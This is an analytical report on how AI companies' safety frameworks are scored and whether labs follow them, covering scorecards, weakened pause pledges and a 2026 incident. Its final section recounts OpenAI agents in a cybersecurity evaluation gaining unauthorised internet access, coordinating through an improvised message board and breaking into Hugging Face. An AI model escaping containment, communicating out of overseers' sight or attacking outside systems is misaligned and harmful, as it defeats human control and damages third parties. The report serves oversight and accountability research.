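Anyone can check these changes by comparing each company's two versions. Outsiders have lost something real, because they can no longer predict as well what the companies will do. The changes do not prove that staff at either company became less careful, and Stelling and colleagues say a company could strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents. But neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it had learned something or was loosening a constraint.

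### What the SaferAI scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for clear capability thresholds even if it set them so high that its tests would miss a dangerous model. It could also score well for committing to outside audits, then hire auditors who lack expertise. The team had no access to internal documents, so it may have underrated careful companies that publish little and overrated companies that make detailed promises and ignore them. The team calls the gain from closing the gap to the peer ceiling substantial only if better frameworks go with lower risk, an assumption it did not test.

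The peer ceiling also supports the sceptics' view. A company with the median score could triple it by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, without changing how it runs its models. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues point out that companies further from the frontier may feel less pressure to carry out what they write, and so find it easier to write ambitiously.

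G42 came third, with 24 per cent. SaferAI, the scorers' organisation, had helped to write G42's framework, as the authors disclose. G42 scored highest, at 90 per cent, on having a management risk committee, on outside audits and on describing the security that each level of capability requires. Part of the peer ceiling therefore comes from a document that SaferAI worked on. This suggests that a company with SaferAI's help can write the kind of text that scores well on SaferAI's criteria, though it doesn't make the provisions bad.

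The scores are also dated, because they cover the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in May 2025 and replaced in February 2026. Williams and Freund call the new version Anthropic's most significant update yet in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It drops Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic had scored 50 per cent for its provisions on halting development, tied with three other companies for the highest score, and would probably score lower on that criterion now. The Future of Life Institute has since criticised the rewrite, though Stelling and colleagues credited Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which the other two companies had not done.

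### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, on subjects such as red-teaming, security and labelling AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies.

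The study split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. A company got a point only if documents it had published itself by the end of 2024 were alone enough to demonstrate the practice. The average company scored 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41.

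Some of the gaps are specific enough to act on. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for all the areas of risk listed in the commitments, including a model's ability to copy itself, and only those two had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who report security flaws, but Wang and colleagues withheld the point because they found no statement that it covered the company's AI systems.

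Some of the points that companies earned are weak evidence of good safety practice. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum to share information because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, though the researchers were not sure that it shared information on risks at all. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

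### What a zero can mean

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a gap here would be alarming. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, according to the paper's text, and the average was 17 per cent.

The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, and the difference comes from a single company. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, is one of eleven companies with a score of zero in the text but has full marks in the table of scores. The average is 16.7 per cent if Palantir scores zero and 22.9 per cent if it scores 100. With only sixteen companies and three indicators, one company's disputed score can move a headline figure by six points.

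A zero may mean that a company has no such measures or that it keeps them private. For Adobe, the researchers entered "No relevant evidence found" under all three indicators: security practices for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about how weights are protected could undermine that protection.

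Some companies may have few model weights to protect. The researchers note that every signatory made the same commitments, including companies that largely do not develop models, and recommend tailoring future commitments to each company's role.

The rule for watermarking audio and images can instead raise a company's score. Anthropic did not make models that produce either, so the researchers gave it all four points by default, as they did for other companies without such models. The average for this commitment was 92 per cent, the highest of the eight commitments, but 84 per cent among the eight companies that did make audio or visual models. Without the four default points, Anthropic would have scored 20 out of 26 (77 per cent) instead of 24 out of 30 (80 per cent). A company's average is difficult to interpret because it could gain points where a commitment did not apply and lose them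 where it had a practice but did not disclose it.

The same problem appears when researchers choose which documents to read. In its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI considered everything a company had made public. For the twelve-company study it read only the safety frameworks, partly so that companies with many publications would not have an advantage. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because a practice missing from the current framework might have been an experiment the company abandoned. The rule is defensible, but it means that at least one lab scored zero for finding unknown risks even though it had done this kind of work.

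### Do the scorers agree?

Two of Wang's team scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator independently, and they agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. If two people each said yes 53 per cent of the time at random, they would agree on about half the pairs anyway (0.53² + 0.47² = 0.50). A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for this by taking the share of the remaining distance that the scorers covered:

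(0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.51.

The scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and full agreement. They disagreed on 117 company-indicator pairs, or about seven of the 30 indicators for each company, before the whole team discussed them and settled on final scores. The vague wording of the commitments was a main cause of the disagreement. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to "advance privacy".

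Agreement between different studies looks better, at least from a distance. Eight companies appear in both.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: safety frameworks | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
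| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.86, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Both teams put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and NVIDIA and Cohere at the bottom. This suggests that the scores measure something stable about the companies, though it may partly be how much they publish. Both teams relied on public documents, and large AI developers with policy departments tend to write more of them.

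The scorers agree much less about the order in the middle. Stelling and colleagues score Meta one point above Google DeepMind. They report that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Google DeepMind also outscored Meta in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, and came third in the July 2026 edition, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

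Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorer counted. They credited only explicit commitments in the frameworks. Meta's framework had concrete scenarios of how its models could contribute to a catastrophe and more detail on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other scorers also considered safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. On this account, the scorecards measure different things and do not contradict each other. A customer still can't tell from them which company's systems are safer, because that requires judging how much a clear commitment matters compared with a good research programme.

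Even within the SaferAI study, whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on how the categories are weighted. Meta scored higher on risk identification, risk analysis and governance, while Google DeepMind scored higher on risk treatment, by 27 per cent to 20. If treatment counted for 40 per cent of the total and the other categories for 20 per cent each, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22 per cent to 21. Giving treatment more weight would be reasonable, because it covers the safeguards themselves.

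Scorecards that agree are not always independent. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 scoring sheet, *Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, has criteria with nearly the same wording and numbering as SaferAI's, so the institute probably used a version of the same list. A reader who treated the two as independent would count much of the evidence twice.

Similar criteria sometimes produced different scores. OpenAI scored 16 per cent for setting a risk tolerance in both the July sheet and the later study, but xAI scored 57 per cent in the first and 13 in the second. xAI replaced its draft framework between the two, which may account for much of the fall. Meta's score also fell, from 33 per cent in the companion sheet, *Risk Identification* (2025), to 23 in the later study, while Google DeepMind's rose from 17 to 22. Stelling and colleagues mention no revision of Meta's framework in that period,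 so its drop probably came from stricter marking or small changes to the criteria.

### When the criteria change

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score AI developers on 100 indicators of openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the drop in 2025 as a deterioration, although several things changed at once.

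The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), said that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field developed. The team kept the original 100 indicators in 2024 and rewrote them in 2025. It added questions on subjects such as how companies acquire data and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter requirements for several indicators so that the information companies disclosed would be useful. A company that published the same facts in 2024 and 2025 could therefore lose points.

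The list of companies also changed. In 2025 the team scored thirteen, including four for the first time: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, roughly eight points higher, so that part of the difference doesn't reflect any company becoming less open. Five companies from the 2024 edition dropped out, so the two averages cover rather different groups.

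The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports on themselves also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, when the team collected their information itself. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. Wan and colleagues say that a company's score depends considerably on the effort it puts into the exercise.

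Some of the decline is still real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, its energy use and its carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Readers can confirm this without relying on the total score. It is a better example of lost openness than the 17-point fall in the average, much of which could have other causes.

When the criteria change, rankings are somewhat safer to compare than averages because all the companies are scored on the same new list, though that list can still favour some companies over others. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. AI21 Labs rose from fourth to first, and Anthropic rose from fifth to second. AI21 Labs' score also increased from 25 points to 66 over the same period, so it did not rise in the ranking only because other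 companies fell.

Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed so that readers can follow a company over time, but criteria that suited the models of 2025 may miss what matters about later ones. A scorer who has to change the criteria could score one year's evidence under both the old and new versions and publish both results. Readers could then see how much of a change in scores came from the companies rather than from the new criteria.

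### The case for counting silence as failure

The scorers have anticipated much of this criticism and publish their reasons, so a reader who disputes a score can look up the passage behind it. For instance, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* explains that Anthropic earned the point for web crawling because it named its crawler and described how websites can opt out. Stelling and colleagues give a quotation, an explanation and suggested improvements for each of 780 company-criterion pairs, more than 100,000 words in all. Two of their researchers made the first assessments, and two others then reviewed every score for consistency.

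The published reasons for scores are more useful than the totals. The conflict over Palantir came to light through the detailed table, and a lab that disputes a zero can point to the document the scorers overlooked. But reviewers cannot tell whether anyone at a company follows a policy by checking each other's reading of it. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to actual practice.

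The scorers argue that companies should publish certain information and lose points if they don't. Stelling and colleagues say they chose criteria that companies ought to document in public. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but in their view this is the accountability that frameworks exist to provide. Wang and colleagues add that the companies made their promises publicly, and that even on the security of model weights, at least one company had met each indicator. Other companies could presumably disclose as much without helping anyone steal their weights.

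The argument is strongest where the scorer wants to measure publication itself. In the Transparency Index, a company that keeps its energy use secret deserves a zero for energy disclosure. The argument is also strong for risk tolerance, since the public can't object to a secret limit. It is much weaker for access controls and insider-threat programmes, which can protect a model even if the company never describes them publicly. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done. A company that scores zero on the security of weights can therefore be fairly criticised for a lack of openness, but it may have kept its promise to protect them.

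Asking a company can sometimes show whether a zero reflects a missing practice or only missing information. When the Transparency Index team requested reports in 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of it was simple, such as a statement that they used no human labour to create training data. The earlier zeros on those indicators meant only that nobody had got an answer from the company. By 2025, however, most of the companies the team contacted declined to submit a report.

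## Do labs do what their safety documents say?

When a company won't answer questions about its practices, outsiders can still compare what it has written with what it does, such as releasing a model, publishing a test result, rewriting a promise or turning down a contract. In 2025 and 2026, one lab ignored one of its own limits within a week of publishing it, others interpreted their rules in their own favour, and four weakened their pledges to pause. One lab also kept a commitment and lost a government contract as a result.

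### Decoupling

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan tried to explain why organisations have so many rules and offices that seem to make little difference to their work. They argued that organisations set up formal structures, such as safety committees, to look legitimate to regulators, funders and the public, who expect to see them. Following these structures to the letter would often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, staff carry on much as before, and everyone assumes in good faith that the structure works.

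Decoupling is one way a lab full of well-meaning people can end up with paper compliance without anyone lying. The people who wrote the lab's safety policy may believe in it, while the engineers who train the models have never read it.

If a lab has decoupled its policy from its work, crossing a limit in the policy should not change what the lab does. It releases the model on the planned date, and managers settle any doubt about the policy's wording in favour of release. A lab that delayed or withheld a release because of its policy would be evidence against decoupling, especially if the decision lost the lab money. A badly chosen limit isn't evidence of decoupling, because a lab can follow a bad rule faithfully. Openly changing the policy isn't clear evidence either, since a lab that ignores its policy has little reason to rewrite it.

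### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025. It consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. (Gallagher draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them.) xAI had given itself three months to finish the framework and missed the deadline, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*.

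In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes such cards as standard in the industry. The omission is weak evidence that xAI broke a promise, because its safety framework was still a draft. It also does not prove that xAI skipped the tests. According to KnowTechie, the company said it had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but did not release the results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic accused xAI of ignoring basic safety practices, but they work for its competitors and could not see its internal tests.

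In August 2025 xAI published its first model card and its final framework, which this time included a limit that outsiders could check. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the criterion for deployment as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

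This is the clearest sign of decoupling at any of the labs. xAI released the model even though it was far over a limit the company had chosen itself. The explanation is also weak. Gallagher points out that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, which is how people use many coding models.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent and so came in just under the limit. Suppose the benchmark had 1,000 questions. The standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), so a model with a true rate of 50 or 51 per cent could easily score 49. A careful lab would set a margin below the limit to allow for this.

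Even if xAI had kept strictly to its limit on MASK, the risk might not have fallen much. AI Lab Watch objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims its developer did not intend. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that xAI had no procedure for deciding about deployment when a model breached a threshold, and called the company's thresholds effectively non-binding.

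### Releases that labs defended

OpenAI came close to disclosing a departure from its own policy in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. As Gallagher reads the Preparedness Framework, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

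In its defence, OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, found the passage unambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the problem, since critics couldn't have disputed its interpretation otherwise. But that interpretation makes the rule very hard to enforce. If a safeguard depends on an ability that the lab can't reliably measure, the lab can keep saying that nobody has demonstrated the ability. The case also shows why mappers need to read past the introduction, which on its own would have led them to record a match.

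Google's dispute was about whether it had released a new model. On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google had promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to run evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further evaluations and that they had shown the release to be safe.

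The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible but unproven. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test the model and failed only to publish the results in time.

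Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.7 is a milder example. Anthropic says its general process for assessing risk includes uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute notes that the evaluations Anthropic listed for Opus 4.7 did not include any. Anthropic may have had a good reason, because it had run such trials on Opus 4.6 and judged the new model less capable than its Mythos Preview. But a mapper who relied on the general description would credit Opus 4.7 with a test that nobody appears to have run on it.

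OpenAI, Google and xAI all went ahead with the disputed releases, as decoupling would predict. However, watchdogs are much more likely to notice a broken rule than one that a lab has followed. If a lab postpones a model for three weeks after a bad test result, outsiders may never learn that it had planned an earlier date. If rules came into question at 20 releases, and labs quietly delayed 16 and pushed ahead with four, the public record would contain only the four violations. These cases show that labs sometimes override or stretch their policies, but not how often they do so.

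### The pledges to pause

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that signed commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments could require them to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not do so safely, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 these four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally as models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks across the board.

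Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Readers may want to discount the reviewers' verdict for this reason, but they can check any changes in wording themselves.

Anthropic made the clearest change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's earlier statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI grew faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic removed the explicit references to pausing in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026. It now says it will put safeguards in place, publish its safety evaluations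 and report on how it handles risks.

Anthropic had weakened the promise before then. Stelling and colleagues found that the 2025 version let the company lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that it would then add little to the overall risk.

Explaining why Anthropic had eased its safety restrictions, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" inside the company, because finding such a capability could force a ruinous slowdown while rivals kept building. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions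 under this pressure.

Karnofsky's account suggests that the policy did affect Anthropic's work, and that the danger was of staff complying with it by deciding that it did not apply. This doesn't fit simple decoupling, because a rule that everyone ignores puts nobody under pressure. A mapper would rate a strict rule with a clear threshold highly, but the stricter the rule, the more a lab has to gain from negative test results. This is a good argument for having someone else run the tests, but a weaker one for dropping the rule, since Anthropic gave up the constraint along with the pressure.

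A less charitable explanation is that Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected to break it. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Laws that penalise companies for departing from their published frameworks may also encourage them to promise less. An outsider could not choose between these explanations without knowing whether the old rule had ever changed a decision at Anthropic.

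Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it justifies a deployment. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. Semafor reported that the company's chief executive has expressed concerns similar to Anthropic's, suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

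By 2025, Meta's and OpenAI's safety documents also left the companies considerable latitude. Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a competitor had a comparable one. OpenAI's senior leaders made all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remained after safeguards, and could decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group.

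The usual argument for such conditions is that a fixed threshold penalises careful companies. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all four companies belong, warned in 2025 that static thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. That is true, and the world gains little if only the most careful lab stops.

But relative limits can rise over time. Suppose two labs each allow themselves to release a model 10 per cent riskier than the other's latest one. If they take turns, the tenth release will be about 2.6 times as risky as the model they started from (1.1^10), and neither lab will have broken its rule.

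In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these statements apply only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause or end it. Someone mapping these companies' practices to a framework could record the endorsements as a commitment, but nobody could show that a company had broken it until all the others had agreed to stop.

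### A commitment kept at a cost

Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, as the Pentagon had demanded. It was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company that had adopted limits on these uses only for appearances would probably have given way. The refusal may have earned Anthropic some goodwill from staff and customers, but it is still much better evidence than any policy wording that the company had really adopted the limits.

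But a lab can refuse a contract term and still not know what its other military users do with its model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, faced questions about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had kept the final decision. If Anthropic can't see how people use its model, it can't know whether its limits work consistently. The institute also lists Anthropic among the companies that once banned military applications and gradually reversed course, so these limits were narrower than its original policy.

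Anthropic's handling of Mythos may be another example. The model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working exploits for them. The institute places it among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions, and Anthropic didn't release a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public until June 2026. Holding back a valuable product is expensive, but fear of lawsuits or a public scandal could lead a company to do it without any safety policy, so the delay alone doesn't establish that the policy caused it. An internal record of what the policy required, written before the decision, would be much stronger evidence.

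### When practice is better than the paperwork

Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a company lacks a practice because nobody there has written it down. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) found several undocumented practices at an AI startup that makes software to train and support industrial workers. The startup employed about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was its AI Governance Officer, which gave him access that outside researchers rarely get.

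In November 2025 he held a 90-minute workshop with eight colleagues: three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner. He and Papakyriakopoulos had drawn 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act. In small groups, the participants wrote down what they already did about each requirement and what more they could do. They then charted each proposal by how much effort it would take and how much good it would do.

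The developers had already met at least part of at least six of the 14 legal requirements through governance work they hadn't thought of as compliance. For example, they had designed the product so that people reviewed the AI's output, and had added notices telling users when they were dealing with AI. A later audit confirmed that these notices met the requirement, so the developers only had to document them.

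They had a much lower opinion of some of the paperwork. They called the value of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible", and rated formal risk management as high effort and low impact because they thought it served auditors more than their own work. Logging was more popular because engineers already wanted a system for tracing faults that customers reported, and the same system would satisfy the legal requirement.

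The startup is also an example of decoupling. It held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, yet its AI governance existed mainly in Jarvers's head and in documents that his colleagues rarely engaged with. One action after the workshop was to explain the certified risk-management process to the team. A mapper working from the company's documents would have credited the company with a risk process that played little part in the developers' work, and could have missed careful design choices that nobody had written down.

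This is one small company that prepared for the AI Act voluntarily, and its products did not count as high-risk under the Act. The participants were answering a colleague whose job was governance, which may have made their answers more polite. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the results for only eight weeks. A lab with thousands of staff may well have a policy team that works less closely with its engineers, or more people whose job is documentation.

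One finding probably does apply to larger companies. Seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources. Engineers under that pressure are likely to neglect documents they consider useless before tests they find useful. If Google and xAI did run the evaluations they never published, their practice was also better than their public record suggested.

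### Why the date of a mapping matters

A single mapping describes a company on one day, but AI companies change their policies and publications quickly. Mapping xAI on three dates would have produced three rather different results.

| Date of mapping | xAI's framework | Published test results |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | Draft only | None for Grok 4 |
| Early September 2025 | Final version, with a limit on dishonesty | Yes, with one new model far over the limit |
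| April 2026 | Revised version | Yes, for Grok 4.20 |

In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported tests for malicious use, loss of control, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and manipulation. When xAI revised its framework in December 2025, it listed the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards it refers to (xAI, 2025), and it cited the AI RMF again in its June 2026 version (xAI, 2026). A reader with only the latest mapping would learn that xAI now publishes more, but not that it had earlier set a limit on dishonesty and released a model that exceeded it a week later.

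Repeating a mapping reveals a weakened commitment only if the framework's items are specific enough. Manage 1.1, the AI RMF's item on go/no-go decisions, is too general. Anthropic would have matched it both before February 2026, when it had a rule about pausing, and afterwards, when it had evaluations and reports but no such rule. SaferAI's criterion on halting development is narrow enough to show the difference.

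An overall grade can hide a change even when the indicators behind it are specific. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from its previous edition so that readers could follow companies over time. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although it had dropped its pledge to pause in between. The institute described the change in its written findings and recommended that Anthropic reverse it.

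A mapper needs to record the exact wording behind each match, along with the document and version it came from. METR gave version numbers for several policies in its December 2025 comparison, including 2.2 for Anthropic's and 3.0 for Google DeepMind's, so later readers can compare those texts with their successors. Anthropic has published both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, the second to satisfy a Californian law. Gallagher describes the framework as significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If a mapper switched from the policy to the framework, Anthropic could lose matches even if nothing had changed at the company.

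Comparing versions of a policy will still miss a lab that ignores its policy without changing it. xAI's limit on dishonesty was a week old and unchanged when Grok Code Fast 1 came out. Catching such a case requires checking each new model against the policy in force when it is released.

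## Would a mapping have flagged the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In the best-documented AI agent incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so checking new releases against the lab's policy could not have caught the problem.

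Nobody seems to have published a mapping of OpenAI's practices to the AI RMF in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident. The nearest thing is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, which graded OpenAI and eight other companies. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and published the index on July 7, four days before the agents first ran their own commands at Hugging Face. Its reviewers were grading safety practices and did not set out to predict incidents, but readers of such grades usually want to know where trouble is likely. Because the grades were published before the incident, hindsight could not have influenced them.

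### The grades before the incident

The institute's researchers gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public material, such as model cards and benchmark results, and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, including OpenAI. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded each company in each domain, from A+ to F, against absolute standards. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ means the experts agreed or were split between a B+ and a D+.

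| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Three companies have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but the institute ranked OpenAI first, citing its broader set of evaluations and varied outside testers. Anyone who used this domain to predict which lab's testing would go wrong in July would not have chosen OpenAI.

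The grade may have been correct. The domain covers how well companies assess their "current flagship models", and the main model in the incident was for internal research only. Testing a model well is also different from containing it. A lab with the industry's most thorough cybersecurity evaluations may, because of them, spend more time than any other lab running capable agents on hacking tasks.

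The Existential Safety domain was more relevant to what failed, since one of its four indicators covers internal monitoring and control. OpenAI's D+ in that domain was a fair warning, but it tied for the highest grade among the nine companies. The warning therefore applied at least as strongly to the other eight, and an incident at any of them would have seemed to confirm it.

### Does the advice to OpenAI count as a hit?

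The index also contained recommendations for each company, and one of the four for OpenAI was to "evaluate internal-deployment risks before broad internal use rather than after". No other company received this advice in the summary. A month after the index's evidence cutoff, OpenAI had a serious incident with a model it was using only internally.

That is less impressive than it looks, because internal deployment usually means that a lab's own staff use a model for work such as writing code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, a test that labs run to find out whether wider use would be safe. OpenAI could have fully followed the advice by running the same cybersecurity tests sooner. The recommendation does not mention isolating the agents, watching them during a test or deciding who can stop the test.

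A recommendation could also match a later incident by chance. The summary contains 30 recommendations to nine companies, including four to OpenAI. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of resembling some later incident by coincidence, the chance of at least one match would be 19 per cent for OpenAI's four (1 − 0.95^4) and 79 per cent for the whole list (1 − 0.95^30). A reader who searched the whole list afterwards for a success would probably find one.

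The advice is at best half right. The reviewers were right that OpenAI was exposing itself to risk before release and that its checks came too late, but they did not identify the activity that caused the harm or the missing controls.

They could hardly have known more, because the most useful evidence about the coming incident existed only inside OpenAI. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on May 26 an agent first gained internet access it was not supposed to have, and an internal team noticed such access before the end of the month. OpenAI therefore had this evidence about a week before the institute's deadline.

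### What OpenAI missed

In late May, the internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. It also saw an agent using an improvised message board, though agents on separate tasks were supposed to have no contact. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation either. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

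The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, 46 days after the first unintended internet access. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19, when it detected a later intrusion into OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face on July 20.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the accompanying blog post, OpenAI wrote "should have". The blog post is more candid, because in it OpenAI accepts that staff had enough information to act.

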